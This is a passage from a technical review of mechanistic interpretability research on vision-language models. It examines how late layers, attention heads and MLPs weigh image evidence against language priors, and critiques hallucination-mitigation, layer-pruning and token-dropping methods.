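The number itself is doubtful. The researchers define the shared part as the smaller of the two separate amounts:

$$R = \min\{I(X_L;Y),\, I(X_V;Y)\}, \quad U_L = I(X_L;Y) - R, \quad U_V = I(X_V;Y) - R$$

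With this definition, either $U_L$ or $U_V$ must be zero, yet both are positive in five of the six tasks. The total averages about 22 bits, although even 900 equally likely answers would carry fewer than 10 bits. The researchers advise caution about the absolute values. Averaging hundreds of image positions also dilutes the few that show the relevant object, which may make the image's share look smaller than it is.

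Wu and colleagues tested whether visual evidence moves into the question's words by blocking attention from the question to the image in all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.6. For questions about spatial relations, $U_V$ rose by 18%, which they interpret as visual evidence that stayed at the image positions. But $U_L$ also rose by 8% for these questions, when it should have fallen because the question's words could no longer receive anything from the image. $U_L$ also rose in two other tasks and fell by less than 4% in the remaining three.

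Most of the measured "language" information therefore can't have come from the image. Some of it probably comes from the question's wording. For example, "Is the car red or blue?" narrows the answer to two words even without the picture. The attention-blocking experiments of Zhang, Yadav and colleagues give better evidence that visual information moves into the question tokens. Even if a late layer's vectors resemble text, a researcher would still have to change the image and find that the output stays the same to show that the layer has lost the visual evidence.

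### Why the two bodies of evidence disagree

The studies differ in what competes with the image, which examples they include and how they read the layers:

| Test | What competes with the image | Examples | Readout | Change in the later layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recoloured objects | Learned colour | All | Logit lens, two answers | Usually towards the image |
| POPE margins | Wrong "yes" or "no" | All, averaged | Logit lens, correct token against the rest | Towards the right answer in two of three models |
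| Conflict-VQA | False passage in the prompt | Split by outcome | Logit lens, two answers | Towards the text in most failures, towards the image in most successes |
| Captions | Plausible absent object | Hallucinations only | Logit lens, likely next words | Often away from correct words |
| Altered counts | Usual count | Wrong answers that match the usual count | Trained probes | Away from the true count |

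Selection is probably the main reason the findings differ. Two studies tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on the same hard POPE questions. Mann and colleagues averaged over all questions and found that the correct answer's margin grows until almost the last layer. *FADE* (2026) separates the questions by outcome and finds that the probability of the correct answer stays high when the model is right and drops in the later layers when it hallucinates. Both findings can be true, because if the late layers add 10 to the margin in 85% of questions and subtract 8 in the other 15%, the average still rises by 7.3.

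Atabuzzaman and colleagues show the same split in their test with short correct options and long wrong ones. On 200 questions, the average probability of the correct option started near 0.25, the level of guessing, both for the questions Qwen2.5-VL-7B got right and for those it got wrong. Layers 20 to 28 then raised it to 0.73 in the 56 questions the model got right and lowered it to 0.10 in the 144 it got wrong. A fixed rule that relied on layers 5 to 12 when option length seemed to sway the final answer raised accuracy from 26.6% to 45.5%, but lowered it from 93.4% to 24.7% when the correct option was the long one.

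Accuracy also depends on **the kind of conflict**. With a false passage in the prompt, LLaVA-1.6 answered 42% of the Conflict-VQA questions correctly, whereas LLaVA-Next, from the same family, correctly named the colour of "this" recoloured object 82% of the time. The questions differ, so the comparison is inexact, but a false statement in the prompt seems to compete with the image more strongly than a learned colour does. Li and colleagues' hypothesis that deep layers retain strong priors from text training doesn't predict this difference, because the model has the same late layers in both cases.

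Changing only the wording can reverse the direction. This happened with "this" and "most" strawberries, and with the different opening words that Watanabe and colleagues supplied in their illusion test.

The model affects the depth at which the change happens more clearly than its direction. On the same recoloured objects, the crossover comes at 40% of depth in LLaVA-Next and 71% in Qwen2-VL-7B. But late overrides and late gains each occur in both the LLaVA and Qwen families, so the choice of model alone can't explain the disagreement.

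The readout explains some of the numbers, such as InternVL2's 58%, but not every override. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* uses a separately trained probe at each layer instead of the output head. Among the wrong answers that matched the usual count, the probe gave the true count a probability above 50% at some intermediate layer in 49.8% of cases for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter one. This happened before the usual count became persistently dominant, at layers where the probe was over 90% accurate on held-out examples. These percentages don't measure overrides directly, because a probe can detect a count that the model never favoured as an answer, but the late decline isn't specific to the logit lens.

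In *FADE*, the right answer starts with a high probability even on questions that LLaVA-1.5 later gets wrong. Zhang found that the same model's middle layers almost never favoured "no" before it wrongly answered "yes". These results conflict if most of the errors in *FADE* are wrong "yes" answers, which is what hallucination usually means on POPE, but they are compatible if most are wrong "no" answers.

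It is also unclear why altered colours tend to win late while altered counts often lose, since both contradict learned knowledge. Colours may be easier to perceive than counts. The difference could also come from selection, because the counting figures cover only wrong answers. The colour data could help to settle this. Qwen2-VL-7B favoured the expected colour at the last layer in 137 examples, and InternVL2-8B did so in 212. One could exclude the examples where the written answer was correct, then count how many of the rest had the image's colour in the lead at a middle layer. The result could be compared with the figure for counts.

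## Finding the components that carry the prior

A readout can show that "red" overtakes "blue" between layers 24 and 28 of 32, but not what caused the change. Each of those layers contains dozens of attention heads and an MLP, and any of them could have raised the score for "red". Three studies from 2026 looked for the responsible component in vision-language models and reached different conclusions.

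### Activation patching, step by step

Take the photograph of the blue strawberry and two questions: "What colour is this strawberry here?" and "What colour is a strawberry usually?" Suppose the model correctly answers "blue" to one and "red" to the other. The image is the same, so some component must turn the different wording into a different answer. Activation patching looks for it as follows:

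1. Run the model on the "usually" question and record the logits. This is the target run.
2. Run it on the "here" question and store the output of every component. This is the source run.
3. Repeat the target run, but replace the output of one component, such as a single attention head in layer 20, with the stored one. Let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Check how far the logits have moved towards those of the source run.

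*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) notes that a full search of a large model takes a lot of compute, because every layer and position needs its own run.

Lietzow and colleagues express the result as a restoration score. Let $\Delta = z_{\text{red}} - z_{\text{blue}}$. Then

$$R = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{source}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}}$$

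A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully reproduced the source run's preference. Suppose $\Delta$ is +2 for the "usually" question and −4 for the "here" question. If patching one head changes the +2 to −1, the score is $(-1-2)/(-4-2) = 0.5$, and the answer flips from "red" to "blue".

If patching the same head in the opposite direction also gives a score of 0.5, the difference moves from −4 to −1 and the answer stays "blue". The head has the same relative effect both times, but it flips only the answer with the smaller lead. Flip rates therefore depend partly on how close the two answers were before patching.

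Patching tests whether a component's output is enough to change the answer. Ablation removes the component's output, usually by setting it to zero, to test whether the answer depends on it. Ablation can miss a component if others have the same effect. It can also exaggerate a component's importance, because the later layers may receive a vector unlike any they normally process. *Overthinking the Truth* suggests using the output's average value instead of zero.

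The choice of runs determines which components patching can identify. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds enough noise to the visual tokens to reduce accuracy to chance, then restores one component at a time. This identifies components that carry visual information, whereas patching between the two strawberry questions identifies components that respond to the wording.

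The position being patched matters just as much. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) compares pairs of images that differ in one edited region. The effect of patching the visual tokens in that region is large in early layers and fades with depth. Patching the last position has little effect until late in the network, when it becomes almost fully effective. This pattern fits the results of Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, who patched shortly before the crossover and found that only the image positions mattered. A study that patches only the last position will therefore mostly find late components, even if earlier components were essential at other positions. This applies to both patching studies below.

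### Attention heads that respond to "usually"

Lietzow and colleagues asked five models both kinds of question about 467 recoloured objects from Visual-Counterfact. The models have 3 to 10 billion parameters and come from the Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-NeXT and PaliGemma families.

These models followed the image too much, which is the opposite of a late-layer override. They named an object's usual colour 92 to 96% of the time with ordinary photographs but only 17.7 to 55.7% of the time with recoloured ones, mostly because they named the colour in the picture instead.

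For the search, the researchers kept only the objects for which a model answered both questions correctly, which left 73 to 212 per model. They patched every attention head at the last position, in both directions, and selected the heads whose scores stood out from the rest. These were 2.5 to 4.8% of all heads, mostly in the second half of the network. Some of them pushed against the patched answer. The "promoting" heads, which moved the answer towards the source run, were only 1.6 to 3.8% of all heads, or 8 to 24 per model.

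Removing all the promoting heads changed 68 to 96% of the answers about usual colours, but only 0.8 to 7.5% of the answers about the picture. Removing selected MLPs had a weaker effect, changing up to 74% of the answers about usual colours in the smaller Qwen model and at most 29% in the others.

The prior is often spread over many heads. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 85.5% of the answers that changed when the researchers removed the whole group of heads stayed the same whichever single head they removed. In PaliGemma 3B, by contrast, removing just one head in layer 15 of 26 changed 58.7% of the answers.

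Lietzow and colleagues conclude that the visual answer is the default and a small set of heads must inject stored knowledge to override it. There are several reasons to be careful with this conclusion.

The selected heads may carry the instruction rather than the knowledge. The two runs use the same image, so the patched outputs differ only because of the wording. Most of the selected heads affect the answer without directly raising the score of either colour word. In the Qwen and LLaVA models, these heads instead direct 19 to 24 percentage points more of their attention to the image when the question is about the image.

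A few late heads do write a colour, but the reported test was for the colour in the image. The researchers subtracted these heads' output for the "usually" question from their output for the "here" question, and the image's colour was among the top 20 words in over 80% of cases. So these heads support "blue" more when the question is about the picture. When the question is about strawberries in general, they may add "red", or they may only stop adding "blue".

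The large difference between 68–96% and 0.8–7.5% also depends on how the researchers selected the heads. As a check, they kept the question fixed and varied the image, which should find heads that read the colour from the picture. Removing those heads gave these results:

| Model | Changed answers about the usual colour | Changed answers about the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 1.4% | 40.6% |
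| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.5% | 9.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 3.8% | 32.1% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 35.7% | 17.4% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 25.7% | 1.8% |

The researchers note that 40.6% is still well below 68% and take this as support for their conclusion. But the asymmetry reversed in three of the five models. Visual answers in those models also depend on particular heads, although less strongly.

Differences in the initial lead could also explain part of the original asymmetry. The models get the "usually" question wrong most of the time on recoloured photographs, so their correct answers may have had only a small lead. A small disturbance would then flip many of those answers while leaving the answers about the picture intact.

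The selected heads aren't specific to colours. The researchers repeated the search on 17 to 33 unusual images per model, such as a snowplough clearing sand, and found most of the same promoting heads. Removing the group changed 38 to 59% of the answers about what is generally true and 4 to 14% of the answers about the picture. The two kinds of question again differed in wording ("generally" or "here"), so these heads could still be passing on the instruction.

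For readers worried about late layers overriding the image, the biggest gap is in the choice of examples. The main analysis used only objects for which the model had answered both questions correctly. This excluded cases where a model says that *this* blue strawberry is red, so it remains unknown whether the same heads cause that error. The researchers do show that removing these heads would spoil many correct answers about strawberries in general.

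### An attention step that brings in the third leg

When models miscount, they tend to give the number their language prior predicts. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* uses 197 pairs of images from VLMBias, such as an ostrich with two legs and the same ostrich with three. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered correctly for 138 of the normal images but only 6 of the altered ones. In 131 of those 138 pairs, it gave the same answer for both images.

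The probes from the previous section could often detect the true count at a middle layer even when the models answered with the usual one. The researchers trained these probes on ordinary photographs that the models had counted correctly. The smaller model's training set had 4,505 photographs with one object but only 53 with nine, so its probes were trained on far fewer examples of high counts. The probes were over 90% accurate on similar photographs, but they may be less accurate on edited animals and logos.

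To see whether this readable information affected the output, the researchers compared how far the edit in each pair moved the probe towards the true count with how far it moved the model's final logits. In layers 12 to 23 of 36 (counting from 0), a shift of one standard deviation in the probe went with a shift of only 0.12 in the logits. In layers 24 to 35, the figure was 0.88. Some increase is inevitable because the final vector determines the output, but the connection strengthened abruptly after layer 24.

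They then ran a patching experiment on the 3-billion-parameter model. They took the vector at the last position from the run with the three-legged ostrich and inserted it into the run with the two-legged one, at one layer at a time. The outcome was the change in the logit of "3" minus the logit of "2", averaged over all pairs with their respective counts:

| Where the researchers swapped the vector | Change towards the altered count |
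|---|---|
| Before layer 27 | 0.067 |
| After the attention step of layer 27 | 0.227 |
| After the MLP of layer 27 | 0.223 |
| After the last layer | 0.301 |

The attention step of layer 27 adds 0.160 to the swap's effect, while the MLP adds almost nothing (−0.003). A swap after the last layer replaces everything the output depends on, so its effect, 0.301, is the full effect of the edit. The restoration score, which is the share of that full effect a swap recovers, rises from about 22% before the attention step to 75% after it.

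The swap moves the answer towards the image, so the attention step in layer 27 brings in evidence for the third leg and is not where the prior enters. Removing that step to suppress the prior would probably make the model even less responsive to the edit.

The full effect is also very small, since a shift of 0.301 multiplies the odds of "3" against "2" by only about 1.35. Little of the evidence may reach the last position, or later computation may discount what does arrive. The swap doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The researchers ran the swap only on the smaller Qwen model and compared the attention and MLP steps only in layers 26 to 28, so other models may use a different layer.

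The researchers also fine-tuned the same model on VLMBias pairs with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers and reasoning in a fixed format. Accuracy on the subset they analysed rose from 11.6% to 65.2%. They then replaced the original model's layers with the trained ones, starting from the last layer. Replacing only a middle range of layers raised accuracy to 24.3%, so most of the improvement required the later layers.

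Replacing only the last few layers wasn't enough. The largest gain came when the replacement grew to include the last 14 to 20 of the 36 layers. Twenty layers reach back to before the middle of the network, so the training seems to have changed a long sequence of steps. The model may also have memorised some answers, because the training pairs came from the same benchmark as the test and the researchers used 30 slightly altered copies of each image. Still, the experiment shows that late layers can learn to support the count shown in the image, so they aren't limited to supplying priors.

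### MLPs that push towards the wrong answer

*FADE* blames the MLPs. Its researchers studied LLaVA-1.5-7B on 50 of POPE's hardest yes/no questions, 40 of which the model answered correctly. They used the logit lens before and after each step to measure how much that step changed the lead of the correct answer over the wrong one. If $m(x)$ is this lead for a vector $x$, the contributions of layer $l$ are

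$$C_{\text{attention}}^{(l)} = m(h^{(l)}) - m(r^{(l-1)}), \qquad C_{\text{MLP}}^{(l)} = m(r^{(l)}) - m(h^{(l)})$$

The average totals were:

| | Attention, all layers | MLPs, all layers | MLPs, layers 16–22 of 32 | MLP, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (40) | +1.2 | +1.7 | +8.4 | +6.0 |
| Wrong answers (10) | +0.8 | −2.0 | −3.5 | −2.4 |

Attention helped the correct answer in both groups, while the MLPs in layers 16 to 22 helped it in one group and hurt it in the other. The researchers infer that attention gathers the visual evidence and that these MLPs add language priors, which sometimes override that evidence.

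The contributions sum to the final lead minus the initial one. A wrong answer must end with a negative lead, so some negative contributions are unavoidable. The informative result is that they come from the MLPs. But with only 10 wrong answers, a few unusual questions could strongly affect the averages.

The choice of layers also makes the contrast look sharper. In the other 25 layers, the MLPs contributed −6.7 when the model was right and +1.5 when it was wrong. Someone who looked only at those layers would conclude that MLPs hurt correct answers and help wrong ones.

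None of this shows that the MLPs' contributions are language priors. An MLP that adds 5 to the lead of "yes" over "no" on every question would contribute +5 to the correct answer when the object is present and −5 when it is absent, without storing anything about forks or plates. An MLP also acts on information that attention has brought to its position, so if attention brought in information about a shape that resembles a fork, the MLP would push towards "yes" because of a visual mistake. Running the same questions without the image, and separating "yes" from "no" answers, would help tell these explanations apart.

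### Why weakening an MLP also weakens its help

The FADE method multiplies the output of one MLP by a constant while the model runs:

$$r^{(l)} = h^{(l)} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\mathrm{LN}(h^{(l)})\big)$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 leaves the MLP's output unchanged, and setting it to 1 removes the output entirely. The POPE experiments on LLaVA-1.5-7B used $\alpha = 0.6$ at layer 18, which keeps 40% of the MLP's output. The method needs no training, and it increased the time per question by 3%, from 118 to 122 milliseconds.

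The same factor applies whether the MLP helps or hurts. On the averages above, it takes away $0.6 \times 6.0 = 3.6$ of support from correct answers and removes only $0.6 \times 2.4 = 1.4$ of opposition from wrong ones. That loss of support would more than cancel the average combined contribution of +2.9 behind a correct answer, yet performance hardly changed. Later layers can compensate, and because vectors usually grow longer with depth, a contribution worth 6 logits at layer 18 may be worth much less at the end. The measured contributions are therefore a poor guide to the effect of weakening the MLP.

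On POPE, the average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) rose from 85.97 to 86.31. At $\alpha = 0.5$, weakening the MLP lowered the score below the unmodified model's for five of the nine layers tested between 14 and 22, including four of the seven that supposedly add the prior. If these MLPs mainly supplied harmful priors, weakening any of them should usually have helped.

Captions required different settings. Completely removing the MLP at layer 20 lowered the share of captions that mentioned an object not in the image from 49.8% to 46.6%, but the captions also mentioned slightly fewer of the objects that were present (78.7% instead of 80.6%). Removing the MLP at layer 16 raised that share to 60%.

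The side effects are clearest on MME, which covers a wider range of perception tasks. With $\alpha = 0.5$ at layer 18, the score fell from 1,506 to 1,431. The reported 13-point improvement came from $\alpha = 0.02$ at layer 17, which leaves 98% of the MLP's output in place. The researchers tuned the layer and strength for each task on the same benchmarks they report, so these gains are probably inflated.

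Results for other models vary. FADE reduced the share of InstructBLIP's captions that mention an object missing from the image from 63.4% to 49.2%, but for the newer InternVL3-8B the share rose from 29.2% to 31.0%. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, the best of the tested layers was 34 of 40. That is 85% of the way through the network, compared with 56% for layer 18 of 32, although the researchers call the two proportionally equivalent. The equivalent layer would be 22 or 23, and weakening layer 22 gave a smaller gain. Anyone applying FADE to a new model would have to search for a layer again and check that answers to ordinary questions don't get worse.

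### What text-only models add

Earlier research on text-only models attributed hallucinations to both MLPs and attention heads. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) studied Llama-2-7B answering questions from accurate retrieved documents. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much each MLP changed the logit lens's word probabilities. MLPs in later layers changed these probabilities more in responses that contained hallucinations.

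Sun and colleagues interpret this as too much stored knowledge entering the residual stream. But the measure doesn't show where a change came from. An MLP that converts information from the document into the right word would also change the probabilities.

They also checked whether the attention heads had missed the relevant part of the document. GPT-4o judged that the heads had found it in 77.5% of the hallucinations. This suggests that the model usually lost the information after attending to it, much as a vision-language model can attend to the right object and still give the wrong answer.

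A causal test multiplied the output of five late MLPs by ten on truthful responses. This lowered the probability of the truthful words more than the same change to neighbouring MLPs did. Adding noise to 32 attention heads that tend to copy text also did more damage than adding it to other heads in the same layers. However, a tenfold increase is far outside normal operation, so the MLP result shows that these MLPs can disrupt a correct answer but not that they normally do.

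Unlike FADE, their correction strengthens the copying heads and weakens the late MLPs only when a detector flags the current token as a likely hallucination. GPT-4o generally judged the corrected responses better. For Llama-2-7B, the token-level detector had an AUC of 0.73 on the main benchmark, so it would miss some hallucinations and flag some correct words. Follow-up detectors include *SEReDeEP* (2025) and *InterpDetect* (2025). *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment* (2025) extends the approach to documents organised as graphs.

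*Overthinking the Truth* (2023) found that attention heads were responsible when the wrong answer came from the prompt. To see which parts of the late layers made false worked examples so harmful, the researchers removed different components of GPT-J after layer 16 of 28:

| Removed after layer 16 | Accuracy with false examples | Accuracy with correct examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.4% | 65.5% |
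| MLPs only | 38.0% | 65.8% |
| Attention heads only | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| Both | 47.7% | 64.0% |

Removing the attention heads gave almost all of the benefit and reduced accuracy only slightly when the examples were correct. Five heads, which attended to the labels of similar earlier examples, accounted for 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and false examples across 14 datasets. The researchers had selected these heads on a separate toy task, so the result is less likely to come from overfitting to the test data. But in GPT-NeoX, a larger model, none of the three removals changed accuracy with false examples by more than one percentage point. A follow-up, *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), identified two further groups of heads that help process false examples.

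### Where the wrong answer is stored

Much of the disagreement between these studies makes sense given where the competing answer comes from. False labels and the false passages in Conflict-VQA are in the prompt, so the model needs attention to copy them to the answer position. The usual colour of a strawberry is stored in the model's weights, so an MLP can supply it without copying. But attention still has to pass that MLP the information that the question is about strawberries, and whether it asks about the strawberry in the image or strawberries in general. Removing either the attention or the MLP could therefore change the answer from "red" to "blue", and each experiment would appear to have found the source of the prior.

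A direct test would use one image and two wordings, where the model gives the visual answer to one and wrongly follows the prior for the other. The sentence pairs that Fang and colleagues built meet this description. Patching both heads and MLPs between the two runs, at the image positions as well as the last one, would show which components carry the error itself. None of the studies here did this. The table therefore lists what each component appeared to do in its own experiment, which may not be where the prior comes from:

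| Study | Model | Component | Depth | What the component appears to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lietzow and colleagues | Five vision-language models | A few attention heads | Mostly the second half, such as layers 17–26 of 28 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Helps to give the usual colour when the question asks for it |
| *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance* | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Attention | Layer 27 of 36, counting from 0 (77%) | Moves the answer from the usual count towards the image's |
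| *FADE* | LLaVA-1.5-7B | MLPs | Layers 16–22 of 32 (50–69%) | Pushes towards the wrong "yes" or "no" in errors, and towards the right one otherwise |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, text only | MLPs, with copying heads | Later layers of 32 for the MLPs | Changes predictions more when the response contradicts or goes beyond the document |
| *Overthinking the Truth* | GPT-J, text only | Attention heads | After layer 16 of 28 (57%) | Copies false labels from the prompt |

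## Removing, skipping or keeping the last layers

If the last eight layers sometimes turn "blue" into "red", the obvious remedy is to do without them. But "doing without them" can mean several things, and evidence that one is safe doesn't carry over to the others:

| Change | Example in a 32-layer model | Which late layers still shape the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Early exit | The output head reads layer 24, and layers 25–32 never run | None |
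| Layer skipping or pruning | Layers 22, 25 and 27 pass on their input unchanged | All the others |
| Late removal of visual tokens | From layer 25, no position can attend to the image | All of them |
| Restricting a correction | A method changes the attention in layers 1–25 only | All of them, unmodified |

### Stopping at an earlier layer

Early exit uses the logit lens to produce the answer from an intermediate layer, rather than to study the model. It saves computation and would prevent any override that happens after the exit, but it would also lose every later repair. Exiting too early can lose almost every correct answer, as Song and colleagues found for exits before layer 18 in Qwen2.5-VL.

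The later layers also determine how a sentence starts. Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *VisiPruner*, asked a model for all the text in a photograph of a shop sign that reads "Luxmi Jewellers". At layer 25 of 32, the top token was "Lux", the start of the shop's name. By layer 32 it was "The", because the model was about to write a full sentence that contained the name. Tracking only the first token would make this look like a correct answer lost in the late layers.

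To judge an early exit, researchers therefore need to score complete answers at every possible exit. The results below for Qwen3-VL, a newer model family, can't replace this test because those models all kept their last layer.

### Removing selected layers

A skipped layer adds nothing to the residual stream, so $r^{(l)} = r^{(l-1)}$. Pruning removes the layer permanently, usually to make the model smaller and faster. Khaki, Safaei and Ginotra (2026) pruned Qwen3-VL-2B and Qwen3-VL-4B in *Understanding Pruning Regimes in Vision-Language Models through Domain-Aware Layer Selection*. They compared each layer's input and output vectors by cosine similarity, removed the layers that changed their input least, and briefly fine-tuned the pruned models.

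They always kept the first and last layers, reasoning that these matter most for combining image and text and for predicting the next token. They didn't test this choice, so their results are no evidence that a model can work without its last layer.

The table shows accuracy for the 4-billion-parameter model when the researchers ranked the layers on mathematical prompts. The percentages are shares of the removable layers, or about 3, 8 and 13 layers:

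| Benchmark | Unpruned, fine-tuned | 10% removed | 25% removed | 40% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealWorldQA (spatial questions about photographs) | 72.3 | 71.6 | 70.5 | 63.0 |
| VStar (small details in cluttered scenes) | 82.2 | 81.2 | 82.7 | 70.2 |
| ScienceQA (science questions with diagrams) | 93.5 | 93.2 | 92.0 | 81.8 |
| Snapask (photographed homework) | 45.0 | 35.8 | 16.0 | 9.8 |
| NuminaMath (competition mathematics) | 64.1 | 52.4 | 25.7 | 10.4 |

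Removing a quarter of the layers barely affects the first three benchmarks but more than halves the scores on the two mathematical ones, possibly because mathematical solutions take many steps. If pruning causes an error in one step in 100, a one-step answer avoids such errors 99% of the time, but a 50-step solution does so only about 61% of the time.

When 10% of the layers are removed, most of the accuracy lost on questions about charts comes from fine-tuning, not pruning. Fine-tuning the unpruned model lowers accuracy on ChartQA from 84.0% to 35.1%, and the pruned model scores 34.5%. The researchers report losses relative to the model before fine-tuning, so the losses they report for pruning include the effect of fine-tuning.

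When few layers were removed, the mathematical ranking selected mostly later ones. Another ranking, which removed earlier layers, preserved more mathematical ability in the 4-billion-parameter model. With 10% of layers removed, that model scored 62.5% on NuminaMath using the other ranking and 52.4% using the mathematical ranking. One random selection of layers also did better than the mathematical ranking on NuminaMath, at 56.8%. On ScienceQA, the mathematical ranking did better than the other ranking, at 93.2% compared with 86.5%. In the smaller model, the mathematical ranking was the best of the six methods for mathematics. The layers that can be removed with the least loss therefore depend on both the task and the model.

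In *Short-LVLM*, Ma, Suo and colleagues (2025) found that vision-language models lose more performance from pruning than text-only ones. They removed the same randomly chosen layers from a vision-language model and its text-only counterpart, with ten random selections at each pruning ratio. With 20% of the layers removed, Qwen-VL-Chat kept 65.8% of its performance, while the text-only Qwen kept 85.1%.

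The researchers attribute the gap to larger differences between the layers' vectors in vision-language models. But the two kinds of model were tested on different benchmarks, and the share of its score that a model keeps depends on how well it can do by guessing. On POPE, for example, a model that falls from 86% to the 50% expected from guessing keeps 58% of its score.

Removing layers at random also does much more damage than choosing them carefully. Short-LVLM removes layers only from the second half of the network and measures similarity on the tokens that receive the most attention. To compensate for each removed layer, it finds the 64 main directions in which that layer's vectors differ from those of a nearby remaining layer, and strengthens these directions in the remaining layer's weights. At a pruning ratio of 20%, Qwen-VL-Chat's average score fell only from 72.4 to 71.1.

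The compensation contributes a lot to such results. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, pruning 30% by ordinary similarity lowered the score on MMBench, a general test of perception and reasoning, from 64.3 to 60.1, while the full method kept it at 64.2. A good score after compensated pruning therefore doesn't show that the removed layers did nothing, since a neighbouring layer may now do part of what they did.

### Why a layer that changes little can still decide the answer

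Suppose the vector at the last position has a length of 100, and a late layer adds a perpendicular vector of length 5 that points from "blue" towards "red". The cosine similarity between the layer's input and output is

$$\frac{100}{\sqrt{100^2 + 5^2}} \approx 0.999$$

A similarity ranking can put a layer among the first to remove even when that layer changes the answer. Suppose the layer moves the hidden state 5 units in a direction that favors "red" over "blue", and each unit shifts the difference between their logits by 0.8. The total shift is 4 logits, which turns a lead of 3 for "blue" into a lead of 1 for "red".

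Averaging similarity over positions can hide a large change at one position. With 600 positions, most of them visual tokens, a layer could leave 599 vectors unchanged and reduce the similarity at the last position to 0.5, and the average would still be 0.999. This may partly explain why Ma and colleagues found that similarity averaged over all tokens was a poor guide to which layers could be removed from LLaVA-1.5-7B.

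A layer can also look unnecessary because other layers make up for its absence. When Fan and colleagues blocked access to the image at layer 20 of LLaVA-1.5-7B alone, accuracy on GQA, a benchmark of questions about objects and their relations, fell from 61.95% to 61.66%. Blocking access at layer 20 and all later layers lowered accuracy to 59.13%. Tests that remove one layer at a time therefore can't show that removing them all together is safe.

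### Weakening a layer when it reverses direction

DeLask, a method that Li, You and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Decoder Layer Skipping*, developed for text-only models, skips layers only partially and only when they look suspicious. It uses the logit lens to get the word probabilities $p^{(l)}$ at each layer and measures whether a layer reverses the change that the previous layer made:

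$$\Delta^{(l)} = p^{(l)} - p^{(l-1)}, \qquad c^{(l)} = \cos\big(\Delta^{(l)}, \Delta^{(l-1)}\big)$$

If one layer raises "blue" at the expense of "red" and the next does the opposite, $c^{(l)}$ is close to −1. When it falls below a threshold (−0.15 in the best setting), DeLask mixes the layer's output with its input:

$$r^{(l)} \leftarrow \alpha\, r^{(l)} + (1-\alpha)\, r^{(l-1)} = r^{(l-1)} + \alpha\big(a^{(l)} + f^{(l)}\big)$$

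The right-hand side shows that this only scales down what the layer adds. The measure can't be used to distinguish an override from a repair, because a change from "red" to "blue" after a move towards "red" also gives a negative value.

On LLaMA3-8B, DeLask raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, from 39.7% to 41.7%. (One table in the paper gives the baseline as 27.72%, probably a misprint for 39.72%.) It improved general knowledge by 0.2 percentage points and mathematics by 0.5.

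Even the larger gain is uncertain. The researchers set $\alpha = \sigma(\beta c^{(l)})$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and got the best result with $\beta = 0.01$. For any $c^{(l)}$ below the threshold, $\alpha$ is then between 0.497 and 0.500, so the method scales the layer's contribution by about half every time and barely adapts. Changing $\beta$ to 0.005 changes $\alpha$ by at most about 0.001, yet accuracy fell by 1.4 points. If such a small change in $\alpha$ can lower accuracy that much, a gain of 2 points may be largely chance.

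DeLask never weakens the final layer. When the researchers skipped layers one at a time, skipping a layer that reversed direction tended to help, except for the final layer. They attribute this exception to training, which fits the output head to the last layer's vectors. This result supports keeping the last layer more directly than the pruning study does, but only for text.

### Hiding the image from the late layers

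Processing hundreds of visual tokens takes a lot of computation, so several methods drop them once the model seems to have extracted the necessary information, while the text positions still pass through every layer. Fan and colleagues found that dropping the visual tokens from layer 26 of 32 onwards barely changed LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on GQA, which fell from 61.95% to 61.91%. Wu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HiDrop*, also found almost no loss in the same model when they removed the tokens after layer 24. They call this "early exit", although only the visual tokens leave. The two teams share several members, so their findings are not fully independent.

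Results from other models are less reassuring. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PlaM*, hid the visual tokens from each possible layer onwards in five models. The table compares the unmodified models with versions that can't attend to the image in the last quarter of their layers:

| Model | Image hidden in layers | GQA, unmodified | GQA, image hidden | POPE, unmodified | POPE, image hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
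| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 25–32 of 32 | 61.9 | 61.5 | 87.0 | 87.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 28–36 of 36 | 60.0 | 49.7 | 88.0 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22–28 of 28 | 60.4 | 52.6 | 87.5 | 87.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 28–36 of 36 | 62.4 | 60.8 | 89.8 | 89.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28–36 of 36 | 61.5 | 59.9 | 88.8 | 88.8 |

On POPE, hiding the image makes almost no difference to any of the models. On GQA, it lowers the scores of the Qwen2.5-VL models by 8 to 10 points. Qwen3-VL-8B loses less than 2 points when the image is hidden from layer 28 onward, but almost 9 when it is hidden from layer 24. The researchers describe a late plateau in which further access to the image hardly helps. This description fits LLaVA and most of the benchmarks, but not the Qwen models on GQA. Part of the difference may be due to the answer format, since POPE questions need only a "yes" or "no", whereas GQA often requires the model to supply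 the word itself.

Even where hiding the image does no harm, the late layers may still use visual evidence. If attention has already copied "blue" to the word "strawberry", hiding the image from layer 25 onward leaves that copy in place, and layers 25 to 32 can still use it. To test this, a researcher could hide the image from layer 25 onward and also replace the vectors at the question's words, but not at the last position, with vectors the model computed for a photograph of a red strawberry. If the answer moved towards "red", the late layers must have been getting the colour from those words.

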